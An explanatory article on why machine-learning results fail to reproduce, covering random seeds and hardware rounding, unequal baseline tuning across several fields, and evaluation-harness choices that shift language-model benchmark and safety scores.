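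Whether this noise matters depends on the size of the effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial data helps a language model with 3 billion parameters. It found large gains on HellaSwag and another test with all three seeds. On a grammar test called BLiMP, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the models trained without the artificial data differed from one another by 1.6 points. A single run would have detected the large gains but could have given the wrong sign for the effect on grammar.

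Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, can be much noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe, changing only the random seed, and had the model always choose its most likely next word so that the test itself added no randomness. The variation from training was roughly twice the benchmark's usual sampling error of ±3.4 points.

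The effect of the random seed also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), five seeds gave very different accuracies on many language tasks but nearly the same accuracy on two others, perhaps because those two have more training data. The researchers also tested the popular belief that seed 42 gives better results and found no evidence for it.

The best recent evidence about hardware comes from Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, for 200 more steps on AMD's MI350X and on NVIDIA's GB200. Both runs started from the same weights, used the same text in the same order, and used a 4-bit number format called MXFP4. The MXFP4 specification defines how to store the numbers but leaves the order of addition and the rounding of intermediate results to the chip maker.

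The losses differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on educational web pages and 1.19% on computer code, and the largest were 13% and 20%. Each step used only one passage of 4,096 tokens, so a single awkward passage could produce a very large difference. We also can't infer from a gap in loss at one step how the finished models would score on a benchmark. Each chip ran its own vendor's matrix software and a different attention routine, so the experiment compares whole systems rather than just the chips.

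Changing the number of chips had a similar effect. In a separate test on AMD hardware, Rhyner and colleagues moved a run from one GPU to four after 40 steps. The loss differed from the uninterrupted run's at the next step, and later by as much as 4.2%. A control run that stopped and restarted on one GPU matched the original exactly, so the interruption wasn't the cause.

Results differ more when numbers are stored in fewer bits. In one experiment, splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens in the 4-bit format as in bfloat16. Companies that move to 4-bit training to save time should therefore expect less agreement between machines, unless they also change how the software adds numbers.

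CertiSum makes the sums exact. Short numbers make this easier, because a 32-bit running total often has room for every digit. The software checks whether any rounding could have occurred and recalculates the doubtful sums exactly. With this method, the AMD and NVIDIA runs matched bit for bit through all 200 steps. On AMD's chips, the method made each training step 12% to 60% slower than ordinary 4-bit training at the larger input sizes.

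Some developers already think this kind of control is worth the trouble. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the system that trained DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic from end to end. If an engineer reruns a step on that system and gets a different number, something other than chance caused the difference.

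## How often has a reported gain come from tuning or code, not the method?

Nobody has measured an overall rate. But when researchers in several fields reran published methods under equal conditions, much of the reported gain usually disappeared. These reruns test the effects of hyperparameters and code, which the experiments on seeds and rounding mostly kept fixed.

When a reported gain comes from tuning or code, the usual cause is an unequal comparison. A team spends months adjusting its new method, but the easiest way to get a baseline is to copy a number from an older paper, which may have used less computing power and cruder code. Papers with Code then listed the two numbers in adjacent rows, with no column for the tuning behind either.

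Unequal tuning alone can produce a lead. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of all reasonable hyperparameter settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 settings will score about 1.5 points above the average setting, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points above. A team that tries 100 settings for its own method and 10 for the baseline will report a gain of about a point. Rerunning with new seeds won't remove this gain, because the better settings do improve the score, but equal tuning would have improved the baseline just as much.

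### An old network with new settings

The LSTM, a network from 1997 that reads text word by word and keeps a running memory, was for years a standard baseline for language models. By 2017 two newer designs had better published results on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. They were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and the NAS cell, which an automatic search had found.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retested all three networks in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). They gave each the same number of parameters and used the same automatic tuner to set the learning rate, weight decay and several kinds of dropout. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table gives perplexity, where lower is better.

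| Network | Penn Treebank, best earlier result at a similar size | Penn Treebank, equal tuning | WikiText-2, equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On the Penn Treebank the LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the newer designs by only 3.2 and 4.3, which reversed the ranking. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more, and they call such tuning "nearly unavoidable" during development. They estimate that a gap of 1.0 is too large to be chance, and the LSTM leads by more than that on both datasets. On a third dataset the LSTM and the RHN were level, but the NAS cell was surprisingly far behind. Melis and colleagues admit that their set-up may have favoured LSTMs, so the safer conclusion is that the newer designs had no real advantage.

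The 10.7 points didn't all come from hyperparameters, since the best new LSTM also had more layers than the old one. WikiText-2, a somewhat larger collection of text, allows a cleaner comparison. Earlier papers had reused their Penn Treebank settings on it. When Melis and colleagues did the same with a one-layer LSTM, its perplexity was 76.3. Tuning on WikiText-2 lowered this to 65.9, with the same code and the same number of parameters. With the Penn Treebank settings, the LSTM would have scored worse than both of the newer designs.

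### Code details that the paper leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Two popular algorithms, TRPO and its successor PPO, try to limit how much any single update changes the program's behaviour. PPO does this with a simple technique called clipping, which many people credited for PPO's better results.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the standard PPO code and found nine further changes that the PPO paper barely described or left out. The code rescaled the rewards, for instance, and chose the starting weights differently. The TRPO baselines had no such changes. (Engstrom and colleagues were following up an observation by Peter Henderson and colleagues, who found in 2017 that an algorithm's final reward depends greatly on the codebase.)

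They then tested both algorithms with and without the extra code on three simulated robots. Each figure is the average reward across at least 80 trained programs.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without it | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra code | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without it | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

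The usual comparison is between the first row, PPO with the extra code, and the last, TRPO without it. On Hopper, PPO leads by 470. Switching from TRPO to PPO adds 99 without the extra code and 47 with it, or 73 on average. The extra code adds 371 to PPO and 423 to TRPO, or 397 on average. The two averages add up to 470, so the extra code accounts for about 84% of PPO's lead. The same calculation gives 81% on Walker2d. On Humanoid, the code accounts for more than the whole lead, because TRPO with the extra code beats PPO by 224.

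Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm doesn't seem to matter much once the code is equal. This overstates the Humanoid result, where the gap of 224 is well outside their margins of error. They also searched for the best mix of code details for TRPO but gave PPO the standard mix, so an equal search might have raised PPO's scores. The main finding doesn't depend on the TRPO version with extra code. On all three robots, adding the extra code to PPO raised scores by more than switching from plain TRPO to plain PPO did.

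### A baseline that nobody reran

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) dates the two classic training methods, the contrastive loss and the triplet loss, to 2006. Many later papers claimed improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

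Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline numbers to one paper from 2016. Its code used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 pairs out of a possible 496. It also set the triplet loss's margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. The margin controls how much further away a dissimilar image should be than a similar one. Most later papers cited these numbers instead of rerunning the old methods.

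The new metric learning methods also had advantages unrelated to the methods themselves. One widely cited paper from 2017 used a ResNet-50 network while its competitors used the weaker GoogLeNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 found a correct match for 48.7% of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogLeNet. The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which the paper didn't mention. A comment in the code put the benefit at 2 points. In most papers, the settings were also chosen by checking accuracy on the test set.

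For their own comparison, Musgrave and colleagues trained 14 methods on the same network with the same image processing. They tuned each method automatically for 50 rounds, without access to the test images, then trained it ten times with its best settings. The table shows how often the nearest image in the collection belonged to the right class.

| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
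|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Online products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The margins of error are at most about 0.4 points, so the gains on cars and products are real. But they are relative improvements of 4% to 5%, a small fraction of what the papers had claimed. CosFace and ArcFace, the top methods on those two datasets, come from face recognition, and metric-learning papers had consistently left such methods out of their comparisons.

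The same settings didn't suit every method equally well. FastAP did poorly with the standard batch size of 32 but caught up with the other methods at 256. Fixing a setting for fairness may still favour the methods that work well with it.

### Changes to the Transformer

Researchers had proposed many improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues rewrote dozens of these in one codebase. They deliberately kept nearly all the settings fixed, training each modified version with the same hyperparameters as a plain Transformer of 223 million parameters.

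Most of the changes didn't help. Most of those that did were small, made the model larger or slower, or were developed in the same codebase. This last group suggests that a method can depend on its original code in undocumented ways.

The team might have written the other changes badly, so it asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the new code. Six replied, and all six said it was correct.

A second objection is that the other methods needed different hyperparameters. To test this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap to the plain Transformer's 2.182. They argue that a useful change should work without special tuning. Their experiment is good evidence about which changes do, but much weaker evidence about how well each could perform with tuning, because tuning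 helped a lot and they tried it on only one method.

Some gains clearly survived. SwiGLU, a different formula for one part of each layer, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling the numbers between layers, lowered it from 1.838 to 1.821 and also made training faster. For comparison, the plain Transformer's loss varied by about 0.005 between seeds earlier in training. Both changes are now part of the standard design that *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

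Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. The baseline averaged 48.3% on twelve language tests, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three seeds. Only two changes produced gains that were statistically significant after correcting for the 19 comparisons. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm gained 0.7. At 3 billion parameters, Softpick kept its gain, but training with HybridNorm broke down with all three seeds.

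The paper's results are better than its title suggests. Seven models, each with one promising change, finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Six of the seven changes had failed the strict test at the smaller size. The baseline was trained only once at 3 billion parameters, so an unlucky seed could explain all seven gains. But if the noise is similar at both sizes, that baseline run would have to be more than four standard deviations below average. It seems more likely that several of the changes help a little, and that one run of each at the smaller size was too few to show it.

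The reruns can also have implementation problems. Zhao and colleagues found that a method called HyperConnections lowered accuracy by 2 points, but their shared code couldn't support part of the original design. The inventors had also reported its benefits at a far larger scale.

### Optimizers under equal tuning

The pattern was still strong in 2025. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, and many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten rivals. They measured

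speed-up = data AdamW needs to reach a given loss / data the rival needs to reach it

For models of up to about 500 million parameters, the researchers tuned every optimizer separately. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change did. For models of 1.2 billion parameters, this would have taken too much compute, so they predicted the best settings from the smaller models. One full search with AdamW at that size showed that the predictions were close.

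Wen and colleagues found that no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. A single baseline setting, the learning rate, could explain most of the gap between these results and the larger speedups claimed earlier. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. On a model of 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. The paper that introduced the optimizer Soap had tuned its AdamW baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

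Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would have handicapped at least one.

In one case the problem was in the code, so checking whether the baseline had been tuned would not have revealed it. The Sophia paper reported that its optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW, whose learning rate had been tuned. But the data-loading code didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With proper shuffling, Sophia was not significantly faster for models under 500 million parameters.

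One family of optimizers, including Muon and Soap, kept a real advantage. These optimizers treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting every weight separately, and they were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on the smaller models. Results from AlgoPerf, an optimizer competition, support a similar conclusion. At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage was so small that it no longer improved test scores, which averaged 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

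A variant of Muon seems to do better. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that the variant stayed 20% to 30% ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and that the lead grew with longer training. The variant also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so that result is open to the same doubts as the results in the older papers.

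Two careful, concurrent studies disagreed about which of two optimizers is better. Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other team did its most thorough tuning with 100,000 or fewer. They say they used larger batches because they had more chips to keep in use. If they are right about batch size, the ranking of the two optimizers depends partly on how many chips the researchers had.

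The ranking also depends on whether researchers compare methods at equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) tested Muon and AdamW on two language models and two image models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, AdamW led on language because Muon's reference code spent more than half the time on the optimizer's calculations. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%, so AdamW's lead may come largely from the reference code.

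Muon also did worse than AdamW without tuning. With one randomly chosen setting, its expected shortfall on a measure of the whole training curve was 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. A laboratory that can try only one setting may reasonably prefer AdamW, even if it ranks lower on a leaderboard.

Even in a fair comparison, a method's advantage in pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, may not last through fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon.

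### Can these studies give a general rate?

People mostly rerun methods they already distrust, so the share of failures in these studies is probably higher than in machine learning as a whole. No study fully answers this objection.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) partly answered this question for recommender systems, which suggest products or articles to users. To avoid choosing only papers that were easy to criticize, they took every full paper from four conference series between 2015 and 2018 that met fixed criteria. This gave them 18 neural-network methods, of which they could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort. Simple methods, after some tuning, often outperformed 6 of the 7. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

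Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues gave each simple method only 35 rounds of tuning. For the neural networks, they used the settings that the original papers had reported as best for the same datasets. This seems fair, since the networks' inventors had a strong incentive to choose good settings.

One of the six was CMN, a neural network whose inventors had reported that it beat every baseline. The baselines included a nearest-neighbour method, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes, but the inventors hadn't explained how they tuned it. On a dataset of scientific articles, CMN put the right item in its top five 80.7% of the time. A tuned nearest-neighbour method scored 81.2%, and a simple method based on random walks between users and items scored 82.3%. On a second dataset, Epinions, CMN beat all the other personalised methods with 42.0%, but recommending the same popular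 items to everybody scored 54.3%.

From these figures, at least 6 of the 18 papers (33%) had this problem. If all 11 papers that the team couldn't reproduce also had it, the total would be 17 of 18 (94%). The range is wide mainly because of missing code and data. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the study and found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks.

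According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved physics equations faster than standard numerical methods, and found that 60 of them (79%) had used weak baselines. Some of the methods in those 60 papers might still have been faster than a strong baseline.

Both counts cover whole bodies of work within a field, but the researchers chose which field to study. Estimating a general rate would require rerunning a random sample of leaderboard entries from many fields with equal tuning, which none of these studies attempted.

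The same habits have continued. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found poorly tuned baselines and no code for hyperparameter tuning in a newer family of recommenders. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) reports that even the papers behind popular methods for learning from databases compare a tuned new model with untuned older ones.

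Other recent reruns have given more support to the original claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retested methods for training language models to make fewer false statements. All but two followed the published trend, although none matched its published numbers in full. The two exceptions are weak evidence against the methods, because the rerun left out one of five training stages for the first and used only a tenth of the training budget for the second. Another method improved factual accuracy more than originally reported. Its original paper also claimed no loss of helpfulness, but the model's helpfulness score in the rerun was far below the published one.

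## How much do prompts and scoring code move a language model's score?

A trained language model can get very different scores on the same test without further training, because its score also depends on how the evaluation harness presents the questions and reads the answers.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, includes a question about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The options are through protein transporters called GLUT4 (the right answer), "only in the presence of insulin", through hexokinase, and through another kind of transporter. Whoever writes a harness has to choose the words around the question, the labels on the options (A to D, or perhaps 1 to 4), their order, and how many worked examples to put before the question. Examples make a model more likely to answer in the expected form, and evaluators usually give five for MMLU.

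Then the harness has to turn the model's output into an answer. A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The harness can let the model write a reply and search it for a letter, or skip the reply and compare the probabilities of the four letters. It can also compare the probabilities of the answers' full text, usually by adding up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. These logarithms are negative, so longer answers tend to get lower totals, and some harnesses divide by the number of tokens to correct for this.

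Suppose the model's most likely next token is "The", at 40%, and the second most likely is the letter A, at 25%. Suppose also that the right answer has eight tokens and a total log-probability of −16, while "via hexokinase" has four tokens and a total of −10, with the other two options further behind.

| Scoring rule | What the harness finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of each letter | A 25%, B 15%, C 8%, D 5% | A, right |
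| Written reply | A reply that starts with "The" | No letter, wrong |
| Likelihood of each full answer | A −16, C −10 | C, wrong |
| The same, per token | A −2.0, C −2.5 | A, right |

The model knows exactly as much about glucose in every row.

### Three scores for LLaMA-65B

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, while Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Hugging Face ran eight models through both and through a third harness, Stanford's HELM.

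The prompts were nearly the same. EleutherAI's added the word "Choices" before the options and left out a line naming the subject. The scoring rules differed more. Berkeley's code compared the likelihoods of the four letters, HELM had the model write a letter, and EleutherAI's harness compared the likelihoods of the full answers. These are the scores of six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
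|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon-40B ranked first only under EleutherAI's harness. LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower under that harness than under the others, while Falcon-7B scored 7 to 10 points higher. As a result, LLaMA-65B led Falcon-7B by 14 points under EleutherAI's harness, compared with 38 under the Berkeley code.

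The Berkeley code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points, although the Berkeley code compares likelihoods and HELM scores a written reply. The five worked examples are the likely reason, because a model that has just seen five single-letter answers will usually write a letter too, and it will be the letter with the highest likelihood. Most of the 15-point gap therefore probably came from scoring the text of the answers instead of their letters, though the prompts also differed.

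Hugging Face points out that a laboratory with a perfect rebuild of LLaMA-65B could measure 48.8%, compare it with the published 63.7%, and mistakenly conclude that its training had gone wrong.

EleutherAI's contributors changed their harness to match the Berkeley code, and Hugging Face reran every model with the new version. Hugging Face later replaced the benchmarks in a second edition of the leaderboard, because it found that some had become too easy and that some models had probably been trained on the test questions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the harness code was public and that submitters couldn't change or withdraw a result. The second edition had evaluated 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025. Its creators said its six benchmarks didn't test the reasoning and agent abilities of newer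 models.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard with standardized prompts. Anyone can read every prompt and prediction, which makes the scores easy to check.

### Twenty-six ways to ask the same questions

The 2023 comparison covered three harnesses and one test. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues later varied the details more systematically and found that changing the order of options or the way of selecting the answer could change a model's rank by up to eight places. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) examined individual questions, using 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 3,679 questions from MMLU and three similar benchmarks under 26 configurations, each a complete set of harness choices.

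Twenty-four of the configurations pair each of four prompts with each of six orders of the options, and the model writes a short reply. In the other two, the harness gives the model only the question and picks the option whose text has the highest likelihood per token. The models always generate the most likely next token, so sampling adds no noise.

Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 30.6% under one configuration and 88.6% under another, a difference of 58 points. At least 36 of those points would remain without the two configurations that use likelihood scoring. Nobody uses a chatbot that way, and Parupudi accepts that readers could reasonably drop both, but doesn't calculate how much of the range would remain. The 36-point minimum comes from the paper's list of the winner and runner-up for every configuration. In one configuration without likelihood scoring, which used digits as labels and a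 particular order of options, the runner-up scored 52.5%. Gemma was neither first nor second there, so it can't have scored more than that.

The same list gives most of the scores of the two strongest models under the other prompts:

| Prompt | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3 14B | First place in six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, ending "Answer with the letter only" | 87.3–88.6% | at most 80.4% | Gemma 6 |
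| Letters in brackets, ending "The correct option is" | 81.5–82.5% | at most 77.4% | Gemma 6 |
| Letters, ending "Your choice" | 74.2–75.2% | 73.7–75.4% | Gemma 4, Qwen 2 |
| Digits, ending "Answer (1-4)" | at most 60.2% | 60.1–62.8% | Qwen 6 |

Shuffling the options hardly changed Gemma's total under any of the three letter prompts. Changing the prompt lowered its total by 13 points even when the labels stayed as letters, and the digit prompt lowered it by at least 27.

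Gemma scores much lower when the labels are numbers, but a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain so large a gap. The harness cuts every reply off after eight tokens and marks it wrong if it can't find a label. Parupudi treats the first and last prompts in the table as a matched pair that differ only in their labels, but the first also includes an instruction to give the letter *only*, and the last doesn't. A model that writes other words first could easily use up the eight tokens before it reaches the number. The parser can also misread a reply, because it converts the text to capitals and looks for a letter from A to D standing alone. The word "a" in a sentence would therefore count as choosing option A.

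Parupudi's published data include a count of unreadable replies for each question, so someone could separate wrong answers from badly formatted ones, but the paper leaves that for later. Until someone does, the 58-point range shows how much a harness can change a score, but not how much it can change the answers a person would find by reading the replies carefully.

### Does the harness choose the winner?

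Four of the 12 models came first under at least one configuration. Two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, came first only under likelihood configurations, by one and three questions respectively out of 3,679. When Parupudi left out TruthfulQA, one of the four benchmarks, Mixtral no longer came first.

Gemma won 16 of the other 24 configurations, by a median of 181.5 questions, and Qwen3 14B won eight, by a median of 98.5. Six of the 24 results were close, with margins of 7 to 27 questions, and all six came from the "Your choice" prompt. If the two models disagree on about 15% of the questions, chance alone would give the difference between their scores a standard error of about 24 questions, so they are effectively level on that prompt. The other 18 results were clear, with leads of 91 questions or more, but all of Qwen's clear wins came from the digit prompt, in six orders. The evidence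 that an ordinary choice of prompt can change the winner therefore depends on the digit prompt, which is also the one with the doubtful instruction.

Mixtral rose from 11th of 12 models under the reference configuration (letters, original order, written reply) to first or second under likelihood scoring, even though its own score fell slightly, from 62.9% to about 61%. The models that had ranked above it fell much further. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, dropped from 83.2% to about 61%.

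Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most. The paper varies one choice at a time, keeping everything else at the reference setting, and counts the questions that a model gets right under every version of that choice. On average, the models got 60% right under all six orders, 40% under all four prompts and 31% under all three scoring configurations. The scoring method had the largest effect for nine of the 12 models, even though it had the fewest versions and so the fewest chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

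The likelihood prompts behind that result omit the answer options, so the comparison changes what the model sees as well as how the harness determines its answer. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the list. In the 2023 comparison, where all three harnesses showed the options, switching between scoring the likelihood of each letter and reading the letter the model wrote made almost no difference. Most of the drop in score probably comes from hiding the options and scoring their full text, rather than from using likelihoods.

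A question is fragile for a model if its answer is right under some configurations and wrong under others. Another of Parupudi's headline findings is that fragile questions account for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbouring models, from which Parupudi argues that the stable questions don't support the ranking. This finding is weaker than it sounds because hardly any questions are stable. For the ten neighbouring pairs with a gap, an average of only 154 questions out of 3,679 are stable for both models, and the other 95.8% are fragile for at least one. If the gap were spread evenly over the whole test, fragile questions would account for almost exactly the share that Parupudi found.

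The rankings still changed a great deal. Compared with the reference, a typical configuration reversed the order of 29% of the 66 pairs of models. Shortening the test to 100 randomly chosen questions raised the average number of models that could come first from four to about five.

None of the 12 models had room to reason before answering, and all the questions had four options. Parupudi doesn't claim that the largest commercial models' scores would vary as much.

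### Safety scores and the rank-flip rate

People also use benchmarks to claim that one model is safer than another. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested how reliable such claims are, using five benchmarks and three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5). TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs measure social bias, ToxiGen covers hate speech, and XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

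For written replies, they combined four prompts, three randomness settings, and zero, three or five worked examples, which makes 36 configurations. Likelihood scoring needs no randomness, so it adds only 12. Four of the benchmarks use both methods, and CrowS-Pairs allows only likelihood scoring. Each model therefore has 4 × 48 + 12 = 204 results, and the three models together have 612.

For any two models, Li and colleagues define

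rank-flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / N

N₊ is the number of configurations in which the first model scores higher, N₋ the number in which the second does, and N the total. A rate of zero means the order never reverses, and the highest possible rate is 50%. The table shows the highest rate among the three pairs of models.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Written replies only | Likelihood only | Orders of three models reached, out of six |
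|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48% (23 of 48) | 36% | 0% | 5 |
| BBQ | 44% | 25% | 8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35% | 36% | 42% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29% | 36% | 17% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25% (3 of 12) | – | 25% | 3 |

If a coin toss decided the winner in each configuration, 48 configurations would give an average rate of about 44%. So for the worst pair on TruthfulQA, the result from one configuration doesn't help predict which model would win in another.

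Much of this variation comes from mixing likelihood scoring with scoring of written replies. On TruthfulQA, all 12 likelihood configurations put Mistral first, Qwen second and Yi last. With the shortest prompt, no examples and a written reply, Yi came first and Qwen last. An evaluator who used only likelihood scoring would always get the same order on TruthfulQA and might wrongly take it for a fact about the models. On ToxiGen and XSTest, using only written replies didn't make the order any more stable.

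The rank-flip rate counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of a hundred. The benchmarks had only 292 or 295 questions each, so the standard error of a score near 60% is about 2.9 points, and some reversals must be due to chance. Li and colleagues repeated four of the TruthfulQA configurations on three random subsets and got the same order each time. This is limited evidence that the order is stable, because each subset contained 80% of the same questions, so the subsets overlapped heavily.

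Some of the configurations may also have failed outright. On both ToxiGen and XSTest, each of the three models had a lowest score of exactly 50.5%, or 149 questions out of 295. The three models are unlikely to have had the same lowest score on both benchmarks by chance. It looks more like the result of giving the same answer to every question.

Li and colleagues found a serious fault of this kind in their own code. Their harness cut prompts off after 2,048 tokens, so when a prompt was longer, the model received the worked examples but not the question, which came at the end. Fixing this and seven other bugs moved individual results by up to 51 points, almost as much as the largest range in the final study.

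Larger models had a narrower range of scores on one benchmark but a wider range on another. In a smaller test with four configurations, the range on XSTest fell from 35 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to 7 for the 32-billion version, but the range on TruthfulQA rose from 49 points to 63. The Yi family showed the same pattern.

### One model in three packages

Most evaluators use an existing harness instead of writing their own. Li and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 7B through three popular ones: EleutherAI's harness, a short version of HELM, and Inspect AI from the UK's AI Security Institute. They asked for the same settings in each, with 300 questions and no worked examples.

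| Benchmark | EleutherAI harness | HELM | Inspect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0% | 68.3% |

Each package drew its own 300 questions, but the 22-point gap on TruthfulQA is more than five standard errors, too large for sampling to explain. HELM gave the lower of the last two scores on TruthfulQA but the higher on BBQ, so no package gave consistently higher scores.

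Li and colleagues matched the settings they could control, but the packages had other choices built in. For TruthfulQA, Inspect AI compares the likelihoods of the answer letters, while EleutherAI's harness compares those of the answers themselves. HELM joins each answer to the question and ranks the results. The packages also wrap the prompt in different standard text. Li and colleagues couldn't say how much each difference contributed without rewriting the tests inside the packages. To reproduce a score, a reader needs the package's name and version as well as the published settings.

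### What one fixed harness solves

Using one harness for every entry prevents the mistake that started the LLaMA argument and stops developers from picking the configuration that gives their own model the highest score. But developers can still tune a model to the chosen format. Errors in the harness also affect every entry, though they lower some models' scores far more than others.

Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, a test in which models read a passage and then count or calculate. The evaluation harness cut off each reply at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12, and no model got any decimal answers right. The scoring code also failed to recognise a number followed by a line break, a format the worked examples encouraged. Better models copied the examples' format more closely and went on to invent the next passage, which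 lowered their scores further.

The harness followed DROP's official code very closely, so comparing the two would not have revealed a difference. Correcting the scores would have required new replies to more than half the questions. The last full update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP. Hugging Face removed the test after three weeks.

A bug can also affect only some entries. In *About GSM8K Scores*, Weyaxi asked why several models had suddenly improved on a test of school mathematics. The leaderboard's team replied that a bug had made the scores of about 150 models much too low, and that the team was rerunning those models.

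The largest correction came near the end of the leaderboard's run. On its set of 1,324 hard mathematics problems, the harness required every reply to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." ChuckMcSneed noticed in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* that this model scored lower than the version without instruction training. The team explained that the model's replies lacked the required sentence, so the harness gave them no credit even when the mathematics was right.

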